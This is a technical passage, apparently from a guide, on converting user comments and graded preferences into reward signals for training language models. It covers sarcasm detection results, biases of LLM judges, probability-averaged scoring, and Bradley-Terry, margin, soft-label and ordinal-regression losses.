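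Recent studies often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sarcastic and sincere texts, as a percentage. In *RAM-SD*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and their own system, built from several GPT-4o prompts, on four datasets.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | RAM-SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAC-V1, online debates | 70.1 | 58.5 | 74.5 |
| IAC-V2, online debates | 72.0 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
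| MUStARD, television dialogue | 65.8 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| SemEval-2018, tweets | 63.2 | 55.8 | 87.1 |
| average | 67.8 | 55.7 | 77.7 |

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it much worse. A prompt that told it to look for contradictions raised the average to 70.7. RAM-SD looks up three sarcastic and three sincere examples that resemble the text, chooses specialised prompts to analyse it, and passes the resulting analyses to a final judge. Without the examples, its average was 75.1, so most of the improvement came from the prompts. On the tweets, however, the examples added about six points, perhaps because they showed the system how that dataset's annotators use the label.

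A similar system reached 77.9 on the same four datasets. *SEVADE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system also outperformed GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5, so these scores are a reason to test the current scorer rather than an estimate of how well it will do.

High scores can also come from superficial cues. In *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a simple classifier based on word counts reached an F1 of 0.660 on one collection of ironic tweets and 0.730 on another sarcasm dataset, while XLM-RoBERTa, a trained language model, reached 0.688 and 0.788. Such cues don't work everywhere. The best simple classifier in *Sarcasm Detection on Reddit Using Classical Machine Learning and Feature Engineering* (2025) was right 56.5% of the time on a set of Reddit comments, half of which were sarcastic.

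Mohammad notes that writing lacks the tone of voice and facial expressions that convey feeling in speech. Sarcasm is still hard for models to detect in recordings, though. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) tested models that take in sound, video and text. On clips from the MUStARD++ dataset, the best general model scored 63.1% macro-F1, and a smaller model with special training reached 72.1%.

Models do even worse when they have to identify the type of sarcasm. *Sarc7* (2025) divides sarcasm into seven types, and the best macro-F1 score was 0.37 out of 1. To assign a reward, a model only has to tell whether the user was pleased, not which type of sarcasm they used.

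### Knowing whether the output failed

Many of these tests leave out the context that would help most. *Small Wins Big* (2026) tested four open models on mixed Hindi and English, with each prompt containing a single sentence and two labels to choose from. A scorer in a reward system can also see the request and the answer, and often a record of what happened next.

The 200 comments from the start of this section show how useful that record is. Of the 140 that contain praise, 40 (29%) are sarcastic. Suppose the builder has an automatic check, such as running the code's tests, that catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of successes. Outputs that fail the check have 36 sarcastic comments and 10 sincere ones, so praise for them is sarcastic 78% of the time. For outputs that pass, the figure is 4%, and neither estimate uses the wording of the comments.

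Relying on the outcome has drawbacks. Essays have no tests to run, and a user may sincerely praise a good attempt that failed. If the check always overrules the comment, the comment adds nothing to the reward. A language model that judges whether the answer failed may also substitute its own opinion for the user's, as some models did when interpreting "possible". It is safer to give the scorer recorded facts, such as test results or whether the user undid the change.

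A user's history can help too. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) found that people's past tweets helped predict when they meant to be sarcastic, but not when readers would think they were. History may also reveal cultural habits or a fondness for polite understatement, which a scorer could otherwise classify as mockery.

### What to do with a doubtful comment

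Even the best scorer will classify some praise with low confidence. The next table compares several rules for handling it, on the same 100 successes and 100 failures. The figures assume a detector that is as accurate as the iSarcasm readers and so flags 28 of the 40 sarcastic comments and 13 of the 100 sincere ones. The last rule also uses the automatic check, and its figures assume that the check's errors are unrelated to the detector's.

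| Rule for flagged praise | Average for failures | Average for successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep it as praise | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| count it at half weight | −0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| treat it as criticism | −0.76 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| drop it | −0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| treat it as criticism only if the output failed the check | −0.70 | 0.97 | 1.68 |
| ask the user, if everyone answers truthfully | −0.76 | 1.00 | 1.76 |

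Dropping the flagged comments does well in the table, but 28 of the 41 dropped comments are about failures. That leaves 87 comments on successes and only 72 on failures. Their overall average is +0.25, although half of the outputs failed and the true average is 0. A reward model trained on these comments also has fewer examples of failures to learn from.

The loss is worse for failures that users find especially irritating. Suppose 80 of 100 comments on one such failure are sarcastic and the detector flags 56 of them. Dropping those leaves 44 comments, of which 24 are sarcastic but count as praise and 20 are plain criticism. The average is slightly positive, so training would still reward the failure. A builder who drops comments should at least count the dropped ones separately for each kind of task and outcome.

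Lowering the weight was right for "I think" because the value was probably correct and only its reliability was in question. With sarcasm, the value may have the wrong sign, and counting the comment as praise at half weight still encourages the failure. However, halving the weight of flagged comments does little damage when most flags are false, as they would be if only 2% of comments were sarcastic. Treating every flagged comment as criticism would then punish many successes.

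Asking users gives the best result in the table, but it interrupts 41 people, including 13 who meant what they wrote. Annoyed users may also be the least willing to answer. If so, the missing replies would again be mostly about failures. "Did this solve your problem?" is probably a better question than "Were you being sarcastic?", because users can answer it quickly and don't have to explain a joke.

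The automatic check works almost as well as asking users what they meant, and it doesn't interrupt them. Its main drawbacks are the work of building it and the risk of occasionally reversing sincere praise. A sensible approach is to use the check where one exists, ask about a sample of the remaining doubtful comments, and use the answers to estimate how often each kind of praise is sincere. If half of the praise is sarcastic, its expected value is zero and it isn't reliable evidence of quality. If 10% is sarcastic, its expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so the builder can keep it at nearly full value.

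## Having a language model score the comment

A general language model can recognize that "a good one would be shorter" is a complaint. Developers can use such a model to read a person's comment on an output and work out what score the comment supports. They can also use one as an LLM judge, which grades the output itself with no person involved.

Scoring the comment and judging the output can give opposite results. If a user writes "far too long for me" about an accurate three-page summary, a model scoring the comment should record that the user was dissatisfied, while a judge might give the summary full marks. Judges are convenient because they can score thousands of answers that no user has seen, but the reward then reflects the judge's preferences. When a prompt contains both the comment and the output, a model asked to score the comment may instead grade the output and treat the comment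 as a hint. A similar problem arose with "possible", where models' knowledge of the facts affected how they interpreted the speaker.

### From an explanation to a score out of 100

Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked on the first job in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*. Eight crowdworkers made about 12,600 judgments of answers to questions about news articles, with five workers judging each answer. Each judgment had a label ("complete", "missing minor", "missing major" or "missing all"), a list of sentences the answer had missed, and a written explanation.

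The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn the label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100. They gave it a rubric, a set of written rules that tie particular faults to particular scores. The rubric deducted 5 to 30 points for minor omissions and at least 40 for a major one. In the prompt, the researchers specified that GPT-4 was scoring the feedback and not the answer. They included the article but left out the answer, so GPT-4 had little chance to substitute its own grade. They kept "complete" at 100 and "missing all" at 0 because people rarely explained those labels in detail.

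Three experts then applied the same rubric to 145 of the judgments. The table gives the average distance, in points, between each method's scores and the experts' average.

| Method | "Missing minor" | "Missing major" | All 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed values of 100, 70, 30 and 0 | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 without the rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
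| GPT-4's average for each label, with the rubric | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

GPT-4 did worse than fixed values that ignore the explanations until it was given the rubric, and then it did better. The last row suggests that reading each explanation was not the main reason, since replacing every score with the average for its label raises the error only from 8.1 to 8.4. Most of the improvement came from better values for the labels, especially from raising "missing minor" from 70 to about 79. The fixed values were also easy to beat, because 70 is the lowest score the rubric allows for minor omissions.

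The explanations did help GPT-4 rank answers that had the same label. For answers labelled "missing minor", its ranking correlated at 0.45 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.05 without the rubric and 0.51 to 0.62 between pairs of experts. This is useful in a reward because a policy that has stopped making major mistakes can only improve by learning which minor ones are worse.

Pairs of experts differed by 13 to 22 points on average for "missing major", compared with 4 to 6 points for "missing minor", so GPT-4's error of 14.4 points for "missing major" is within the range of human disagreement. The rubric may partly explain the experts' disagreement, since it sets a minimum deduction for major omissions and leaves most of the rest to the reader.

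Rescoring didn't increase agreement between the crowdworkers either. The average correlation between two workers' rankings was 0.33 with the original labels and 0.32 with the new scores. Wadhwa and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to preserve real differences of opinion. A builder who uses the finer scale still needs a later step to handle differences in how people use scales.

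Because the experts and GPT-4 followed the same rubric, the study tests whether a model applies the rules as people do. It can't show that 5 to 30 points is the right deduction for a minor omission. The builder still has to decide that, but can easily revise the decision by rewriting the rubric and rescoring old comments, without asking anyone to judge the answers again.

### Labels for the parts a comment mentions

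A single score for a whole answer rewards its faults along with its merits, even if the score is accurate. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, instead had GPT-4o turn each comment into labels for single steps. Their 26 participants watched an agent cross a grid in ten moves and wrote comments to guide it onto a path that only they could see. One wrote that steps 1 and 2 were correct and that the agent should go above the clock, one of several objects on the grid. GPT-4o can use such a comment to mark two squares on the agent's route as good, along with the square above the clock, which the agent hasn't visited. The agent used the labels to update its estimate for each square, then planned a new route.

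The researchers compared this with sentiment scores like those in the robot game, with choices between two routes, and with two kinds of true reward that a real system wouldn't have.

| Feedback | What each score applies to | Runs | Exact path found after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| true score for the route | the whole route | 50 | 0% |
| true score for each step | single steps | 50 | 25% |
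| sentiment of a comment | the whole route | 41 | 0% |
| choice between two routes | all steps where they differ | 56 | 0% |
| comment read by GPT-4o | squares it mentions | 45 | 0% |
| the same, after instructions to the participants | squares it mentions | 51 | 25.5% |

Finding the exact path is a strict criterion, so the researchers also counted how many steps were off it. On this measure, comments with instructions did better than sentiment scores (p < 10⁻¹³) and choices between routes (p = 0.002). They did not differ significantly from true scores for each step (p = 0.18). Each person contributed several runs, which the statistical test treats as independent, so the p-values are probably too small, but the advantage over sentiment scores is large enough that this doesn't matter.

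Some of this advantage probably comes from the finer targets rather than from GPT-4o's reading of language. In the first two rows of the table, which involve no language, true scores for each step led to less than half the error of a true score for the whole route. People in the sentiment condition were also asked for verdicts such as "horrible" or "amazing", so they had no reason to write the details that a better model could have used. A cleaner comparison would have GPT-4o reduce the same detailed comments to one score per route, but the study has no such condition.

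It does contain a good test of reading ability, because the researchers ran the same comments through other models while keeping the finer targets. These are the average numbers of steps off the path after four comments:

| Model | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| sonar-reasoning, from the company Perplexity | 4.5 | 2.3 |

A better reader and better comments each removed about two steps of error, and together they removed more than four.

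The instructions, only two paragraphs long, told people to say which positions were good or bad and to avoid comparisons with earlier attempts. Without them, people wrote comments like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which GPT-4o couldn't interpret because it couldn't see the path or the star. Its labels led to results no better than those from choices between routes (p = 0.55). With the instructions, comments stayed at about 17 words, but the labels became 19% more accurate. A sentence of guidance next to a comment box could therefore help as much as using a better model.

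About 30% of the labels were still wrong. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared five models, 84% of the labels that all five produced were correct, versus 43% of those that only one produced. A builder could run several models and keep the labels that most of them agree on.

### Favourite numbers

Models that give numeric scores use some numbers more often than others, whatever they are scoring. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports 64,000 scores on a scale from 1 to 100, with peaks at 60, 70, 80 and 90 and many numbers hardly used. In *CBEval* (2024), a model that graded 1,000 essays tended to give multiples of 5, most often 65. GPT-4's scores for the crowdworkers' explanations were all multiples of 5.

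Newer models still have this habit. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen different ranges, then converted every score to a scale from 0 to 100. On the range from 0 to 5, it gave the top score 79% of the time. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. Converting that score gives

(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.8,

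or 80 out of 100, so answers that earned full marks on one range often lost 20 points on the other.

Even the choice between ordinary scoring ranges affects the scores. Asking for a score from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 5 lowered the average on all six sets of tasks. On a test of following instructions, the change shifted 28% of the scores by more than 10 points. Some of those shifts must be ordinary inconsistency, because model judges don't always give the same response the same score.

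Telling the judge what earns the maximum score made its scores on different ranges agree more closely, especially where quality is easy to define. For mathematics problems, the share of scores on the 6.2 to 7.2 range that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 5 range fell from 65% to 3%. For open-ended requests, it fell only from 97% to 72%.

Scores bunched at the top also waste training data. If each answer independently had a 79% chance of the top score, all four answers would receive it in 39% of groups. Every advantage in those groups would be zero, so the policy would learn nothing from them. The real share could be higher because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

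Some models use more of the scale than others. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen models gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems scores close to 10 out of 10, while two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the range. Rewording the prompt shifted the GPT-OSS scores but hardly changed the ranking. Correlations were above 0.9 when the researchers averaged 64 runs for each solution. The scale matters less to a builder who only needs to pick the best answer than to one who averages rewards.

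### Averaging over the possible scores

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. A scorer that writes "4" may have given "5" almost as much probability, and the printed score hides this. G-Eval, a method from 2023, recovers the information. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, the model first writes out the steps it would take to evaluate the text. The method then averages the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

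score = Σ *s* × *P*(*s*).

The same formula works for comments. Suppose a scorer has to classify two comments as "okay", "good" or "amazing", and gives these invented probabilities:

| Comment | okay | good | amazing | Average with values 1, 2, 3 | Average with values 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nice, that'll do" | 35% | 60% | 5% | 1.70 | 1.75 |
| "Really nice, thank you!" | 10% | 60% | 30% | 2.20 | 2.50 |

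"Good" is the most likely label both times, so a builder who keeps only that label gives both answers the same reward. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves more generally that two different sets of probabilities can have the same most likely score but different averages. The model in this example supplies only the probabilities of words. The builder chooses the value assigned to each word and can change it later without running the model again.

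*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. Using the average score identified the better answer more accurately than using the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, switching from the most likely score to the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%, and that of the small model Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2% to 79.3%.

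Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain came from breaking ties. Its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and averaging gave the right answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counted as half right, breaking ties added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points. Comments sorted into a few labels produce many ties, so averaging should help there too, though the study didn't test comments.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring reduced the benefit of averaging. The explanation follows one line of argument, and the model then puts most of the probability on a single score. For GPT-4o, the typical spread of possible scores fell from 10% of the scale to 4%. With averaging, Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. These judges date from 2024 or earlier and were not built for long reasoning, so the loss may be smaller in current models.

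When a company doesn't let users see the probabilities, a builder can run the scorer repeatedly with some randomness and average the scores. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) describes doing this with 20 runs per text. If the model reasons before it scores, its reasoning can differ between runs, which should restore some of the lost spread.

An average score can also hide a lot of uncertainty. If a model gives "oh, brilliant" an equal chance of deserving 1 or 5, the average is 3, the same as for a comment that plainly means "okay". The variance is 4 for the first comment and 0 for the second. A builder who also records the variance can give the first comment less weight or ask the user what she meant.

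Averaging doesn't remove a model's preference for particular numbers, because the preference affects the probabilities themselves. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measures this preference by asking models for random numbers. An unbiased model would choose each of five numbers 20% of the time. If a model chooses 4 in 40% of its random answers, the full correction halves the probability of a 4 when the model scores a text, then rescales all the probabilities to total 1. The paper tunes the strength of the correction on examples with human scores.

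The method helped on some tasks and not others. When five small models rated the coherence of summaries, the average squared error fell from 2.15 to 1.02. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the task closest to rewarding a policy, it fell only from 1.75 to 1.69. A builder should therefore test the method on the intended task before adding it.

### Order, direction and repeated runs

A judge choosing between the levels described in a rubric is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that a level's position in the list affected the choices of six judges on four datasets. The direction of the effect varied by model. When one prompt covered several criteria, their order also mattered. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes tests of the order of the levels, the symbols used for them, and the score attached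 to an example answer. Asato and colleagues cite it as evidence that small changes to any of the three can shift scores substantially.

Reversing the numbers is a more demanding test. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), seven judges scored the same texts under two rubrics, one with 5 as "excellent" and the other with 1 as "excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions should reach the same verdict either way. To allow for ordinary inconsistency, the researchers also ran the normal rubric twice. These are the results for summaries scored from 1 to 5:

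| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same verdict when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |

Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, was the most consistent when the same prompt was repeated, partly because it tended to give particular numbers. Reversing the numbers lowered its agreement by 17 percentage points, compared with 4 for GPT-5.4, and left the two models with almost the same agreement.

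GPT-5.4 gave 86% of the summaries the same score both times, so about one in seven got a different score the second time, even with the temperature set to zero. Group normalisation can turn these differences into strong training signals, as it can with differences in how generously raters score.

Averaging the normal and reversed scores brought judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. The gains were small, at most 0.04 in correlation. The comparison was also with a single run, and averaging two runs in the same direction would remove some of the noise too. Still, a builder who can run the judge twice per comment loses nothing by reversing one of the runs.

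The reversal affected six of the seven judges least when they checked whether a summary's claims matched its source, and most when they judged coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check a criterion against a text, although safety, which also had fairly explicit criteria, didn't fit the pattern. If they are right, a model should score comments more consistently than essays, because it can check its verdict against what the user wrote.

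### Judges and answers that admit doubt

Hedges cause problems for language-model judges as well as for word lists. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" in an answer change a judge's verdict. Its first part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, each in a plain, a confident and a doubtful version with the same content. The judge is given a reference answer and must label each version correct or incorrect.

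These are the shares of answers that judges accepted, among 844 that people had marked as correct:

| Judge | Plain | Confident | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Confident phrases mostly made little difference to the judges' accuracy and never improved it, but doubtful phrases made some judges much less accurate. Neither had much effect on people, whose accuracy on a sample of 100 answers was 87.3% for the plain and confident versions and 87.0% for the doubtful ones. The human study was small, with three people for each version, but it found nothing like GPT-4o's drop of 19 points.

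Using GPT-4o's verdicts as a reward would teach a policy to stop expressing doubt. If an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one 0, the doubtful wording lowers the average reward for correct answers by 0.19. Among 156 wrong answers from the same source, GPT-4o accepted 17.9% in the plain version and 11.4% in the doubtful one, which lowers the average reward by about 0.07. The policy gets more reward for sounding sure whether or not it is right, so training would remove the phrases that warn users about possible errors.

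A second part of EMBER has 823 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to an instruction. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 93.3% of the time when both were plain and 88.3% when only the correct one was hedged. The effect can be much larger when neither answer is clearly wrong. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added phrases expressing doubt to the stronger model's answers.

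All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Larger judges were generally steadier, but GPT-4o was far more sensitive to expressions of doubt on the factual questions than the older GPT-4-turbo, so a builder can't assume that a newer model is free of the problem. A builder can easily repeat the test by adding "I'm not certain, but" to answers known to be correct and counting how many verdicts change.

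### A prompt for scoring comments

The evidence favours splitting the task between two prompts, though no one has tested this exact combination. Most of the supporting studies used language models to judge outputs rather than to read comments.

The first prompt is used to establish what the user said. It contains the request, the stage of the work, the output, the comment and any recorded facts, such as whether the code passed its tests. The model lists each remark in the comment and notes which part of the output it concerns, whether it is a verdict or a suggestion, and whether it seems doubtful, tactful or sarcastic. The model needs to see the output at this stage, because otherwise it can't tell what "the slow bit" refers to. The prompt should include an instruction to report the user's opinion even where the model disagrees, and should allow "no verdict" as an answer. Letting the model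 reason does no harm here, because it isn't yet producing a score whose probabilities the reasoning could narrow. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues likewise had GPT-4o decide whether a comment was an evaluation or a correction before it assigned any labels.

The second prompt turns the list into a level. It contains the remarks, the request, the stage of the work and the recorded facts, but leaves out the output, as in the work on crowdworkers' explanations. That makes it harder for the model to grade the output itself, and it keeps hedges in the answer away from the score. The prompt has these parts:

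1. A statement that the task is to score the user's opinion of the output, and on which quality, such as completeness.
2. About five levels with names in words, such as "failed", "poor", "okay", "good" and "excellent". Words avoid the pull of favourite numbers, though models may have favourite words too.
3. A description of each level in terms of what a user would say, including what earns the top and bottom levels.
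4. Example comments for each level. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used three examples per level in rubrics that a model applied to 16,108 test questions, and the model's ratings agreed well with people's. Their rubrics measured how demanding a question was, so they support the format more than its use for opinions. Because examples can themselves sway scores, it is worth checking a second set.
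5. An instruction to reply with the name of one level and nothing else, so that the probabilities remain informative.

The builder runs the second prompt twice, with the levels in opposite orders, and averages the probabilities. Ordinary code then multiplies each probability by the value the builder chose for that level, adds the results and records the variance.

Take the comment "Good start, but the code can be more efficient". The first prompt should produce two remarks, a favourable verdict on the program as a first version and a mild criticism of its speed. Suppose the second prompt gives "poor" 5%, "okay" 45% and "good" 50%. With values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the score is

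0.05 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.61.

That is almost the same as the 0.6 this comment first received, but the builder now also has a separate record that the complaint was about efficiency. If the training method accepts rewards for parts of an answer, the builder can give the slow loop a lower reward than the rest of the program.

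## Setting values for graded labels such as slightly better

The 0.61 in the last example depends on values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 that the builder simply picked. Comparisons offer another way to find the distances between values. A user who has seen two drafts may write that the second is "slightly better", and many developers collect such judgments as graded preference labels, which record which of two outputs is better and by how much. A reward model trained on enough of these labels can estimate how far apart the outputs are, but someone still has to choose a number for "slightly".

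### What annotators choose between

For its Llama 2 models, Meta collected over a million comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. Annotators had to pick one answer and then call it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" (*Llama 2*, 2023). NVIDIA has released two public datasets with similar labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one with about 9,000 pairs, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 40,476. Both datasets use "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction and have no option for a tie.

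Comparing two answers directly reveals differences that separate ratings miss. The HelpSteer2 annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. They still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose two answers had the same rating.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models learn from comparisons through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers output A to output B as

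P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*t*)).

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the chance for the output with the higher reward to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it minimizes the loss −log σ(*d*), where σ is the logistic function and *d* is the reward of the chosen output minus the reward of the rejected one.

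The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning. One of NVIDIA's reward models scored answers in a standard test between −33.5 and 2.7, and Wang and colleagues warn that such a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The formula also has no term for "slightly" or "significantly". According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce graded labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The reward gaps then depend entirely on how consistently people choose. Suppose 99% of people prefer an essay without a typo to the same essay with one, which corresponds to a reward gap of log(99/1) = 4.6. Suppose also that only 80% prefer a correct answer to a plausible wrong one, because the rest didn't check. That gap is log(80/20) = 1.4. A policy trained on these rewards would gain over three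 times as much from removing a typo as from correcting a factual error. Keeping the graded labels could fix this, since most of the 80% would presumably have said "much better" and most of the 99% "slightly better".

### Margins, weights and soft labels

Developers have used three simple repairs. The first subtracts a margin *m* from the gap, which makes the loss −log σ(*d* − *m*). A pair with a margin of 3 needs a gap of 3 to reach the loss that a pair with no margin has at a gap of 0. The second repair multiplies the loss by a weight, giving −*m* log σ(*d*), which has the same effect as showing the model the pair *m* times. The third uses a soft label, a probability *p* that the chosen output really is the better one:

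loss = −*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log σ(−*d*).

This is lowest when σ(*d*) = *p*, so each soft label has a target gap of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The margins below are one of two sets Meta tried, and the weights are NVIDIA's. The soft labels are an example from *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

| Label | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Target gap of the soft label |
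|---|---|---|---|---|
| significantly (or much) better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| negligibly better / unsure | 0 | none | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The margins are evenly spaced, and so are the soft labels, which are ten percentage points apart. But the target gaps that the soft labels produce are uneven. Moving from "better" to "significantly better" adds 1.21 to the gap, while moving from "negligibly better" to "slightly better" adds only 0.48. The weights only determine how much each pair counts when the model can't satisfy all of them, and don't specify a gap.

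Of the three repairs, only soft labels can narrow the gap between two rewards. Suppose the reward model already places a "slightly better" pair 2 points apart. Plain Bradley-Terry and the weighted loss both push the rewards further apart with a strength of 0.12, and the margin loss does so with a strength of 0.27. The soft label pulls them together with a strength of 0.13, because the gap is larger than its target of 1.10. The other three losses would not penalize the model even if the pair ended up 10 points apart.

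The choice of repair can change which output scores higher. Suppose 40 of 100 people call A significantly better and the other 60 call B slightly better. The following gaps fit this pair best under each loss.

| Loss | Output with the higher reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| plain Bradley-Terry | B | 0.41 |
| margins | B | 0.40 |
| weights | A | 0.69 |
| soft labels | A | 0.12 |

Weighting counts a stronger preference as more votes, so A gets 120 and B gets 60. Margins change almost nothing here, because once a gap is well below its margin, the gradient is already near its maximum and a larger margin adds little. Whether A should win depends on whether one person's "significantly" can be compared with another's "slightly".

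### What the simple repairs achieved

In Meta's test on its helpfulness data, adding margins slightly increased the reward model's accuracy, meaning the share of new pairs in which it gave the higher reward to the answer the annotator had chosen.

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
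| 1, ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins also pushed the rewards into a high and a low cluster, and larger margins did so more. For a builder who wants "good" and "amazing" to get different rewards, that seems a serious drawback for a gain of half a percentage point. Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling". *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes deriving margins from the reward model's own confidence instead of setting them by hand. This saves the cost of human labels but loses whatever the raters knew about how much better one response was than another.

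NVIDIA compared all three losses on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, using RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which one of two answers is known to be better. Plain Bradley-Terry and margins both scored 91.5, and weights scored 92.7. When training started instead from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, plain Bradley-Terry scored 92.7, margins 93.0 and weights 93.7. Weights scored highest both times, but by at most 1.2 points, and plain Bradley-Terry scored highest on reasoning tasks in the first comparison.

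The evidence for weights over margins consists of small differences on RewardBench, a benchmark its users have since abandoned. Wang and colleagues used weights again for HelpSteer3 without repeating the comparison. By then they considered RewardBench unsuitable for the best reward models, whose scores had passed 95%. The benchmark also contains accidental clues, such as formatting that differs between correct and incorrect answers to mathematics problems.

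### Learning the cutpoints

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these repairs comes with an account of how a person arrives at a label. They borrow one from statistics, called ordinal regression. It assumes that the annotator senses the reward gap with some random error and compares it with a series of cutpoints, the boundaries at which one label gives way to the next. Now let *d* be the reward of A minus the reward of B, and let *c*_k be the upper cutpoint of label *k*. Then

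P(label is *k* or lower) = σ(*c*_k − *d*),

and the probability of exactly label *k* is the difference between two neighbouring values.

Suppose there are three labels, "B is better", "about the same" and "A is better", with cutpoints at −1 and 1. If A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, the probability of "B is better" is σ(−1 − 0.5) = 18%. The first two labels together have probability σ(1 − 0.5) = 62%, so "about the same" has 62 − 18 = 44% and "A is better" has the remaining 38%.

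| Reward gap | "B is better" | "About the same" | "A is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 44% | 38% |
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 73% |

Training adjusts the cutpoints and the rewards together to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. If annotators rarely say "about the same", the cutpoints on either side of that label move closer together. With those cutpoints at −0.5 and 0.5, the chance of that label when the rewards differ by 0.5 falls from 44% to 23%.

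The HelpSteer labels need six cutpoints because there are seven labels, including "equal", which comes from averaging several annotators. Every label except the two extremes has a boundary on both sides. If "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, its probability is highest at a gap of 1, so training shrinks a wider gap, as it does with soft labels. With cutpoints at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, the labels from the 100 people in the earlier example would put A ahead by 0.43.

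Without regularisation, this method can keep increasing the scale of the rewards and cutpoints indefinitely. Once the model has fitted every training pair, so that each reward gap lies between the right cutpoints, doubling all the rewards and cutpoints makes every label more probable. For a gap of 0 labelled "about the same", moving the cutpoints from ±1 to ±2 raises the label's probability from 46% to 76%. In an experiment without regularisation, the cutpoints kept growing throughout training. The remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared cutpoints. Penalty factors between 0.1 and 5 worked well, and smaller ones left training unstable. The data therefore determine the relative spacing of the labels, but the overall scale depends partly on the penalty factor that the builder chose.

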